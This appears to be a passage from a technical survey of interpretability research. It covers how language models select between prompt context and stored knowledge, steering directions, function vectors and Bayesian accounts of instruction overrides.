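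Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit gives 5, as it should. Now suppose the researcher instead swaps the direction halfway between the first two units, which replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ and leaves their difference alone. The sum is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap also produces the source's output, although neither unit carries the number to the output in an ordinary run. It works because the disconnected unit has different values on the two inputs, and swapping the sum turns part of that difference into activity in the dormant unit.

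Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in a feed-forward block that had seemed unimportant in earlier analysis. Swapping the whole block between prompts slightly strengthened the right name, but swapping only that direction reduced the right name's lead by 47% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself.

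The method sometimes works. Intervening on one direction in the residual stream reduced the correct name's lead by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The effect was still about 128% in a corresponding check. Makelov and colleagues see this direction as a faithful representation of the order of the two names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations everyone would want to accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

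The objection has some force for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer puts the "illusory" direction in the place of the third unit and moves the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" to other directions. Which direction counts as the real carrier then depends partly on how one describes the network. They reply that in GPT-2 small such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, so the distinction there is less arbitrary.

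The illusion matters less if the goal is only to change the model's answer, because either kind of direction can do that. But only the faithful kind is evidence about processes in the intact model.

### A standard for claims of two processes

A researcher who claims that recall and copying are two processes in a particular model should be able to show the following:

- Swapping the state that carries the recalled answer changes what the model recalls and leaves what it copies unchanged, and the reverse is also true. Because distinct variables should not interfere, swapping both at once should give the combined result that the algorithm predicts.
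- The two-process algorithm predicts the outputs of swaps better than a one-process algorithm that gives the same ordinary answers. Model B is the minimum comparison for anyone who also claims a selector.
- The map from activations to variables is simple, and it scores far higher on the trained model than the same search does on an untrained copy.
- The result holds for subjects and wordings that played no part in the search.
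- The swapped states vary in ordinary runs, and the effect survives after the researcher removes any part of them that later layers cannot read.

A model could fail one of these tests and still have more than one process. The search may have covered the wrong layer, or the network may store the variable in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

Head removal meets only part of this standard. Models could still recall facts without the context heads that Jin and colleagues removed, but Gemma's recall also got worse, so the removal affected more than copying. Head removal is also a poor way to distinguish a selector (model A) from a set of scores (model B). When the heads supporting the stated answer are removed, model B gives the stored answer because it now has the highest score. Model A does too if its selector switches to "memory" when there is nothing to copy.

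## Evidence for a setting that selects between context and memory

Removing attention heads can't show whether a language model has a selector, because a network that only scores the possible answers could respond to the removal in the same way. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) searched for a selector more directly by testing whether a single internal state determines if a model answers from its prompt or from what it learned in training. Such a state would be a controller, and according to the argument from one distribution, a language model cannot contain one.

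### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

A typical prompt contains the false statement "The capital of France is London", the instruction "Ignore the context" and a question about France's capital, so the right answer is Paris. A paired prompt is identical except that its instruction is "Only listen to the context", which makes London the right answer. Any difference in how the model processes the two prompts therefore comes from the instruction.

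Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions. A model that always copies from the prompt therefore scores 0%. They needed a model that did the task reliably, so they fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples.

They then ran both twins and replaced the attention outputs at the last position of one run with those from the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer in either direction. These layers might bring in the answer itself, or they might bring in the instruction, which later layers use to fetch the right answer. For the stated answer, the second explanation fits better, because that answer remained improbable at every layer up to 24 when the researchers decoded the model's intermediate states.

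In further swaps, the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed the answer. The stored answer came mainly through attention in layers 13 to 18, and the stated answer mainly from layer 24 onwards. Neither answer transferred well unless the swap included layer 24, and they suspect that this layer retrieves whichever answer the earlier setting selects. These layer ranges are approximate, since several different sets of layers could produce the same reversal.

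### One number at layer 16

Minder and colleagues next looked for the setting itself in the residual stream after layer 16, using a version of distributed alignment search limited to one direction. Let h be the stream at the last position and u a vector of length 1. The product u·h is a single number that measures how far h lies along u. The search adjusted u until swapping only this number between twins reversed the answer as often as possible. The researchers could then replace the number with a constant c:

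new h = h − (u·h)u + cu

The value of c is 6 for "answer from the context" and −6 for "answer from memory". If u·h is 4 and c is −6, the state moves 10 units along u and doesn't change in any other direction.

For this test they deleted the written instruction, which makes the twins identical. Without intervention, a model using greedy decoding would give both the same answer and score 0%. With the direction set by hand, the fine-tuned model scored 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions.

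The same two constants worked for many kinds of questions, from capitals to people's citizenship, so a single number can't hold the answer itself. The Xbox prompt was meant to provide this kind of evidence, since a real selector works for any subject. The researchers did not run the other test, putting a strongly stored answer into a run set to "context" to see whether the model gives that answer instead of the one in the context. They swapped stored answers only in prompts that told the model to ignore the context.

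### What fine-tuning might have added

Fine-tuning could have created the direction, in which case it would be weak evidence about ordinary models. Minder and colleagues therefore applied the same direction to versions of Llama without the fine-tuning. The ordinary instruction-following model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% when its prompt had no examples, which they attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. But with ten examples in the prompt, the steered base model did better than it had with written instructions, and better than the steered fine-tuned model. So the base model may have scored 0% only because base models rarely answer a chat-style question in one word.

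This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning created the direction from nothing. It also suggests that some instruction overrides happen because the instruction fails to set the selector, not because it competes with memory and loses. If the ordinary model does better when someone sets the number by hand, written instructions may often fail to move the number far enough.

The researchers also measured the gap between the number's values under the two instructions in each version of the model. Versions with a larger gap performed better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlation was also above 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Since the number varies without intervention, the direction isn't one of the dormant directions that worried Makelov and colleagues. But fine-tuning or added examples could increase both the gap and the accuracy, so the correlation does not show that one causes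 the other.

Another limit is that the setting worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. In arithmetic questions, models were better at using a statement such as "(5+1)/2=7" than one that changed only an intermediate step, such as "5+1=8". The setting may therefore partly control copying rather than the use of context in general.

### Independent tests in 2026

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, included Minder's method in a comparison on four models. The questions came with passages in which a false answer replaced the true one. The table shows the share of responses that contained only the stored answer, or only the passage's answer, before and after steering towards that source:

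| Model | Stored answers, before and after | Passage's answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% → 53.5% | 49.4% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 50.8% | 36.7% → 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% → 58.6% | 52.6% → 60.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% → 52.1% | 45.8% → 54.6% |

Every change went in the right direction, but several were small. The passage contains the answer, so a switch turned fully to "context" should produce that answer almost every time, but it did so in at most 61% of cases. The original figure was 83%, and part of the difference may be because the two studies scored answers differently.

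Lou and colleagues also built their own direction by subtracting a model's average internal state after a question with a contradictory passage from its average state after the question alone. It worked somewhat better than Minder's in all four models. On Llama, a direction built from one dataset raised the share of stored answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on another, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, the dataset the iPhone prompts come from.

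Their controls weaken the claim that the direction represents a choice between sources. Steering with a direction built from an irrelevant passage instead of a contradictory one still raised the share of stored answers on the first of those datasets from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original direction. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the difference between having a passage and having none. Steering towards memory also reduced accuracy on questions that came without a passage, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. A direction that only selected memory should have left these answers unchanged, since the model had no other source. Lou and colleagues call the direction "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism".

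It also has a weak effect on instruction-following in general. Steering improved scores by only 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points on two tests of how well models follow rules about the form and content of their answers.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that researchers can steer models towards either copying from the context or recalling from memory, but that copying is easier to induce. Success in steering towards recall also varied widely between models. At the best layer, steering restored the stored answer to 66% of one set of questions in Gemma 2 2B but only 25% in OLMo 2 1B. In the table above, Llama and Gemma moved further towards memory than towards the passage, so copying is not always easier to induce. How easily a model can be steered in each direction probably depends on the model, the prompts and where the researchers intervene.

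### A switch or a weight

The setting could be an on/off switch or a weight. Only a weight would let a strong source determine the answer when the setting favours the other one. Results from Lou and colleagues suggest a weight. When they gradually increased the strength of steering, the overall share of stored answers rose smoothly, and some individual responses were mixed or hesitant at intermediate strengths. The strength of the passage's evidence still mattered when they steered Llama towards memory. Between the weakest and strongest evidence they tested, the share of stored answers fell from 56.8% to 47.9% with steering, and from 33.7% to 17.1% without it.

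These results don't rule out a switch. Lou and colleagues added a fixed amount to the internal state, but prompts started from different points, so each could have needed a different amount to cross a sharp threshold. It would be more informative to replace the existing value, as Minder and colleagues did, and test values between −6 and 6.

Changing the task has a similar effect to steering. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models followed the context nearly 100% of the time when the task required using it, but only 6% to 71% when the task required their own knowledge. A model's certainty about its stored answer affected this lower rate. The result is consistent with a weighting between context and memory, but also with a selector that takes this certainty into account.

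### Entropy neurons

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, proposed that a few neurons in the last layer suppress copying from the context. These "entropy neurons" write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. They can still affect the output because they make the residual stream larger, and the model divides the stream by its size before computing the logits. If the divisor rises from 10 to 12.5, a lead of 2.5 logits shrinks to 2, and the odds fall from about 12 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The probabilities become more even, but the top answer normally stays the same, so it would be surprising if these neurons often determined whether a model used the context or its memory.

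The prompts repeated a false statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. This changed the source of the answer, such as from context to memory, in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases across five models. In three of them, the change was larger than nearly all the changes from removing random sets of neurons, so the effect was probably real.

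Removing entropy neurons seldom caused the predicted shift from memory to copying. In Llama 3 8B, 0.5% of the answers that had come from memory changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.9% when the researchers removed random neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, none did. Most of the new copying in Llama came from prompts on which the model had previously given neither answer. Entropy neurons may slightly affect copying, but they do not select between context and memory.

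### A default that recognition switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different kind of selection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. By default, one circuit makes the model decline to answer. When a question concerns something the model has learned about, a group of features (internal directions that respond to particular content) inhibits this circuit and the model answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to a model but the model lacks the relevant facts, and it may then invent an answer.

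*Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 study, found similar directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing these directions made the chat version refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The directions also disrupted the later attention heads that normally carry information about the entity to the end of the prompt. They seem to track recognition, whether or not the stored fact is right. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that steering still worked for the Eiffel Tower in Arabic, although the model wrongly placed it in Dubai.

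Recognition therefore controls whether the model answers or refuses. It is also a clear case of one part of a language model inhibiting another, which most of the evidence on recall and copying does not provide.

### Whether selection settles a conflict or prevents one

A model can have a setting that selects between context and memory without any conflict between two answers. The setting at layer 16 might stop the model from fetching one answer, or it might determine which of two fetched answers reaches the output. Only in the second case does the model have two answers that could conflict.

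If layer 24 fetches only the answer that the setting calls for, as Minder and colleagues propose, the two answers don't compete at that layer. Other details suggest that both answers are sometimes present. The layers that bring in the stored answer, 13 to 18, overlap with those that bring in the instruction, so recall could begin before the model has fully set the selector. Minder and colleagues also describe layer 24 as suppressing the stored answer, which implies that it was already present. But they identified layers 13 to 18 with prompts that called for memory, so it isn't clear that those layers do the same when the prompt calls for the context. Researchers could check by setting the number to 6 and testing whether the stored answer still appears in layers 17 to 23.

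The evidence only partly supports competing processes for recall and copying. The answer from memory and the answer from the context arrive largely through different layers, but both depend on layer 24. The evidence is stronger for answering and refusing, because changing the recognition signal can produce either response and the refusal circuit is active unless something inhibits it.

Monitored conflict would require a signal that responds to the interference and changes how the model handles it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, found a candidate in Llama 3 8B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal state whether a passage contradicted or supported its stored answer. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers but reached about 90% accuracy around layer 14. A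 second probe, which predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, was most accurate around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before selecting a source.

The order alone doesn't show that the decision depends on the detection. A probe can find information that the network never uses, and passages with a substituted answer may be more surprising than the originals as well as contradicting memory. To show that the model monitors conflict, researchers would need to change the signal at layer 14 without changing the passage, and then see the number at layer 16 change.

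## Overrides explained as inference about the task

The prompt has to determine the value of any setting that selects between context and memory, and the task-inference account of overrides focuses on that step. On this account, a language model estimates which kind of text it is continuing, and so which task the text calls for, and responds accordingly. For example, a text that says "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" and then begins the sentence again might come from a logic exercise, where the next word would be "Google", or from a page that quotes a mistake and corrects it, where it would be "Apple". An override then results from a poor estimate, or from a sensible one in which the instruction counted for less than what is usual in the training text. This explanation doesn't require a second process that overrides the instruction.

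Some overrides fit this explanation well. When the reasoning model in Jang and colleagues' study misread the altered rabbit puzzle, it solved the famous version instead. Most texts that look like the famous puzzle are meant to be that puzzle, so an odd word in one is quite likely to be an error.

### The Bayesian form

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed the formal version to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 considers "Polish" the most probable next word. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of a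 short biography (name, nationality, occupation). Predicting the document well requires inferring the concept from the words so far, and the same ability works on a prompt. With "task" for their "concept", the probability of an answer is a weighted average over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights. Each task's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task:

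P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

For an instruction override, two tasks are enough. Suppose the familiar task starts out 20 times as probable as the unfamiliar one, and the instruction is 8 times as likely to appear in text that calls for the unfamiliar task. Then

odds for the familiar task = 20 × 1/8 = 2.5

P(familiar task) = 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) = 0.71

If each task allows only one response, the model gives the familiar response a probability of 71%, so greedy decoding would produce it every time. The instruction still had an effect, since without it the probability would have been 20/21, or 95%.

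If 71% of such texts continue in the familiar way, the model's 71% estimate is correct, even though the model didn't do what the user asked. But if the instruction should have counted as 80-to-1 evidence against the familiar continuation, the correct figure was 20%, and the model made a mistaken inference. A user can overcome a strong prior by adding more evidence to the prompt, but a model that systematically underestimates instructions needs different training.

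Examples add evidence in the same way. If each one favours the unfamiliar task by 2 to 1, five favour it by 32 to 1, and the familiar task's probability falls to 38%. Xie and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. They assumed that the model predicts its training text perfectly, that the correct concept is one of those behind the training documents, and that each example is informative enough to outweigh the prompt's unusual format. The second assumption is the most doubtful for overrides, because the instructed task may hardly appear in the training text.

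They also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. But the order of the examples also affected the results, as it does in real models, and weighing independent examples would not by itself explain this.

### Extracting a task and moving it to another prompt

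If a model infers a task, we might expect some internal state to carry the result. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for one in several steps:

1. They ran a model on prompts with examples of one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and averaged each attention head's output at the last position.
2. They paired the inputs with random answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
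3. They ran the model on these spoiled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured the rise in the right answer's probability.
4. They averaged the rise over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept 10 of 448.
5. They added up these heads' average outputs for one task, which gave that task's function vector.

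The researchers tested a vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers, and counting the model's correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Spoiled examples, without and with the vector | No examples, without and with the vector |
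|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can call up. The vectors had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation in the layers that follow rather than simply adding the answer.

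One of their tests in effect induced an override. They gave GPT-J sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which should be completed with a word of similar meaning. GPT-J produced the opposite only 2.4% of the time, but 52.7% of the time with the function vector for opposites. Changing a state that carries the task was enough to make the model give the wrong kind of word. This supports the idea that a wrong task estimate could cause an override, though it doesn't show that natural overrides happen this way.

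Hendel and colleagues proposed a simpler method at about the same time. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, explain it with prompts such as "small → big" followed by "fast →". The researcher copies the whole residual stream at the final arrow, called the task vector, and uses it to replace the state at the arrow in another query. This overwrites everything computed at that position so far, whereas a function vector is only added to the existing state. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this difference as one reason why task vectors worked better in later layers. Because a task vector is a copy of the whole state, it may also carry information unrelated to the task.

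Both methods have limits. With either kind of vector, models could pick out the negating word in a sentence, with accuracy of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in the newer Qwen3-4B. When asked to find the part of the sentence that the negation applies to, they scored between 0 and 50%, even though the test again included only queries they could answer from examples. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, found that function vectors also failed to carry numerical functions in a small network trained on them. Their alternative learns a weight for every head instead of adding up a chosen few, and it worked on both numbers and text.

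A vector that produces the right answers need not be a general representation of the task, either. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) measured how a model's internal state differed between "next" and "previous" for the numbers 0 to 15, then added that difference to runs on the letters a to p. If the operation were portable, the answer should change from the next letter to the previous one. Only one of 36 transfers planned in advance passed both rounds of testing, with one style of prompt in one model. Many of the others never reached the causal test because the model did the tasks too unreliably, so the result is more a reason for caution about strong claims than evidence that portable operations are rare.

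### How examples combine

Under Bayes' rule, independent examples multiply the odds, so they add to the log odds. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside models, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B. They extracted a function vector from each prompt, then got a separate vector for each example by blocking attention so that the last position could read only that example and the query. A weighted sum of the separate vectors explained at least 87.5% of the full vector's variance on average. Injecting this sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect.

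Some prompts also included ambiguous examples. If the task is to capitalise a word, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, but "river → River" is not. In Bayesian terms, an ambiguous example has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the estimate of the task. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones, especially when the examples could exchange information through attention. This is roughly what an inference account predicts.

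The match with Bayes' rule is incomplete. A head's attention weights sum to one, so it tends to average the vectors from ten consistent examples, whereas Bayes' rule adds up their evidence. The fitted weights also depended on an example's position in the prompt, with heads tending to favour recent examples. A network that only averaged its inputs, with more weight on distinctive items, might show the same pattern.

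All these vectors come from examples, and Yanaka and Yamamoto deliberately left instructions out of their prompts. But an override begins with an instruction, so the task-inference account applies to overrides only if a sentence like "Answer with the opposite" produces much the same internal state as ten pairs of opposites. A direct test would extract a vector from each kind of prompt, inject both into the same queries, and check whether the same heads produce them. Two findings make some overlap plausible. *Patches of Nonlinearity* found vectors that form just after an instruction and appear to select a circuit. Minder and colleagues' direction came from pairs of opposite instructions but also worked in a base model whose prompt contained examples.

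### Belief dynamics

A more quantitative version comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat examples as evidence about a task, and treat steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, as a change to the prior. With N examples and a steering strength of m,

log-odds for the new behaviour = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

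Here b is the log-odds before any examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent is below 1, so each additional example counts for less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples beyond which the new behaviour is more probable than the old one.

For example, let b be −3, which means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the familiar behaviour, and let γ and α both be 0.5. Without steering, 0.5 × √N has to reach 3, which takes 36 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 64.

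The experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The examples in the prompt gave the answers of a particular character, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. Instruction-following models normally don't answer this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated, and steering shifted the curve left or right. The equation's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting, and with the crossover points at 0.97. The results were similar on a task closer to an instruction override, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" exchanged meanings.

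That is impressive accuracy for four fitted numbers, but the equation fits average behaviour better than individual responses, and it covers only a choice between two behaviours. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini, and the relationship no longer held under very strong steering. The fit also doesn't depend on the terms being beliefs, because any system that adds a fixed bias, a steering effect and a slowly growing effect of examples before the softmax would follow the same curve.

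### Whether weighing evidence is already a conflict

The 71% example resembles a conflict when written in logarithms. The prior adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the familiar task's score, and the instruction subtracts ln 8, or 2.1, leaving a lead of 0.9. The result would be the same if a recall head had added 3.0 and a copying head had subtracted 2.1. By the definition used earlier, the prior's and the instruction's effects are opposed contributions if parts of the network supply them and researchers can vary each one separately. Bigelow and colleagues come close to showing this, since they could change the effects of the examples and of steering independently. So the task-inference account conflicts only with stronger claims, such as that rival processes produce overrides.

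The inference account may still be compatible with competing processes, because Bayes' rule describes what a system computes, in Marr's sense, not the mechanism that computes it. The formula given by Xie and colleagues is a sum over tasks. The most direct way to implement it would be to compute "Apple" under the familiar task and "Google" under the other, then weight the two answers and add them. A network that did this with separate routes would have competing processes and would also perform exact Bayesian inference. Another network could settle on one task first and compute only that task's answer. Its output would usually differ slightly, because it would lose the uncertainty about the task unless it chose the task at random.

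The account also risks fitting any result, because some likelihood ratio will always turn the prior odds into whatever odds a model ends up with. If the familiar response has a probability of 95% after a forceful instruction, one can say that the instruction was weak evidence. The account can be tested only if researchers fix some of the numbers in advance, as Bigelow and colleagues did when they predicted results for new steering strengths.

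### Departures from Bayes' rule

Another way to give the account content is to test properties that any Bayesian must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which says that imagined data should not change a prediction on average. For example, a Bayesian who starts out thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees three heads and a tail, gives heads a probability of 2/3. If she imagines a fifth toss, her next prediction is 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. The average is unchanged:

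2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

Falck and colleagues showed models a set of observations, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 observations of zeros and ones, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often didn't. Models left that range more often when they generated 100 more. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

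Failing the test shows that a model isn't an exact Bayesian, but not how far off it is. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects predictions when it shouldn't, and measure how much worse the predictions are than an ideal Bayesian's. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was only 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the ideal Bayesian's, and the 14B version's was 0.011 higher. (Predicting a fair coin gives a log loss of 1 bit per flip.) They first mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the model's probabilities to avoid extreme losses. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian's than to a simple count of past frequencies, especially after few observations.

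Departures from Bayes' rule also occur on ordinary questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, yet the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Models do worse when they must state their beliefs as numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating stated beliefs, although modern reasoning models that could run code came very close to following it.

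These tests are only indirect evidence about overrides. The martingale test applies to data whose order doesn't matter, but the order of an instruction and the text after it does matter. A model could make poor inferences about coin tosses and still infer tasks sensibly. Approximate inference would be enough to explain many overrides if researchers can show that the errors come from the task estimate.

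### Predictions that differ

The two accounts make different predictions about well-known facts. Suppose a model thinks factual text is 20 times as probable as a redefinition exercise. In factual text about a fairly well-known product, the maker's name is right 90% of the time and "Google" appears by mistake 1% of the time. For a very famous product, the figures are 99.9% and 0.01%. In redefinition exercises, "Google" appears 2% of the time. Once the prompt has said that Google made the product, the odds for factual text are

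fairly well-known: 20 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 10 to 1

very famous: 20 × 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.1 to 1

The true answer then has a probability of about 82% for the fairly well-known product and only 9% for the famous one, because a blatant falsehood is better evidence that the text isn't meant to be factual. If recall and copying compete, the famous product should instead produce more true answers, because recall is stronger. Just over half of the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested tended to give the stored capital more often for common countries, which counts against the simple form of inference about the task, at least for those models. A defender could give each answer, rather than each task, its own prior, but the account would then be a set of scores for answers, like model B among the causal tests.

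Another difference concerns words that both tasks allow. In the table, the two tasks have equal weight, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.59, the other task's answer 0.01, and a shared third answer 0.40.

| | Apple | Google | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task alone | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Instructed task alone | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Average over the tasks | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
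| Two routes that add to the logits | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Uncertainty about the task leaves the compromise answer with a probability of 0.40, but adding the two routes' logits multiplies their probabilities and makes that answer nearly certain. Few experiments on overrides could detect this difference, because they usually compare only two answers. Chughtai and colleagues found the additive pattern in ordinary factual recall. Whether it also holds between an instructed task and a familiar one is still unknown, but should be fairly easy to test.

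An ideal reader inferring the task would ignore irrelevant text, because it is equally likely under either task. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted irrelevant paragraphs, some models' answers shifted strongly, in opposite directions for different models. This is evidence against the claim that models infer the task well. Competing attention heads could explain the shifts more easily, because extra text changes where the heads attend. But the shifts could also arise if a model infers the task from poor learned estimates of how probable such text is.

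Removing components is another way to test whether a model settles on a task before computing an answer. If it does, damaging the parts that carry out that task should produce a bad answer. If another route has already computed its own answer, that answer should take over. When Jin and colleagues removed attention heads, the other answer mostly did appear, which favours rival routes, but suppressing the copied answer in GPT-2 small often produced some third word. Neither result is decisive, because the surviving route may have become active only after the damage. Researchers would also need to find the losing answer in the intact network.

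## Experiments in which an instruction opposes a familiar response

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that contradict a stored fact, such as who makes the iPhone. Fewer experiments test instructions that go against a habit from training, such as instructions to use a common word in a new sense or to solve a puzzle whose usual solution no longer works. These experiments are closer to what people mean when they complain that a model ignored their instructions.

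### Words with a temporary meaning

Wang's redefinition prompts, such as the one in which "doctor" means "forest", have the most careful controls. A direct comparison of the instructed answer, "forest", with the familiar one, "hospital", would be hard to interpret, because the two words differ in other ways, such as how common they are. The neutral versions, with a word like "class" in place of "doctor", avoid this problem because the two possible answers stay the same. If S is the logarithm of the instructed answer's probability divided by the familiar answer's,

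interference = (average S over the neutral prompts) − (S for the conflict prompt)

S is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor". The interference was therefore 8.61 nats, but "forest" was still well ahead.

Wang used 176 such items, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, which means the familiar association cut the odds of the instructed word by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was largest for arbitrary new meanings, such as "apple means river" (3.97 nats), and smallest for antonyms, such as "small means big" (1.16 nats).

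Wang measured the strength of a familiar association by how strongly each model preferred "hospital" to "forest" in a prompt with no redefinition. For arbitrary meanings, each extra nat of this preference was associated with 0.20 nats more interference. The slope was 0.19 for technical senses, such as "thread means process", 0.15 for ambiguous words like "jaguar", and 0.03 for antonyms, which isn't reliably different from zero. The antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of "a word related to" it, which might explain the lower slope.

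This growth fits either a stronger recall route or a stronger prior, but the slopes are shallow. If the ordinary preference carried over in full, each extra nat of preference would add closer to one nat of interference. (Noisy measurements also flatten the slopes, as does the part of the preference that only reflects how common the two words are, because the neutral prompts share it.) So if there is a recall route, it probably loses most of its strength when the prompt redefines the word. On the Bayesian account, the model assigns a high probability, but not certainty, to the usual meaning not applying.

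### What restores the instructed word

Wang then used activation patching to look for the internal states that could undo the interference, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The patches came from the neutral prompt and covered up to three positions. For "small means big", these are the defined word ("small"), its new meaning ("big") and the later "small" in the question. The measure was the share of the lost lead that a patch recovered:

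R = (patched lead − conflict lead) / (neutral lead − conflict lead)

Patching all three positions recovered 92 to 106% of the lost lead, depending on the model. At the same layers, the best pair of positions, which was always the two mentions of "small", recovered 59 to 89%.

Near the input, patching both mentions of "small" is almost the same as typing the neutral word instead, so it isn't surprising that this helps. The state at "big" is more interesting, because that word is identical in the two prompts. When Wang took only this state from a different item and left the other two patches alone, recovery fell in all 142 cases. In every model, the average lead was then smaller than with no patch at all. These are the average changes in logits for Gemma-2-2B:

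| Source of the state at the new meaning | Instructed word | Familiar word | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

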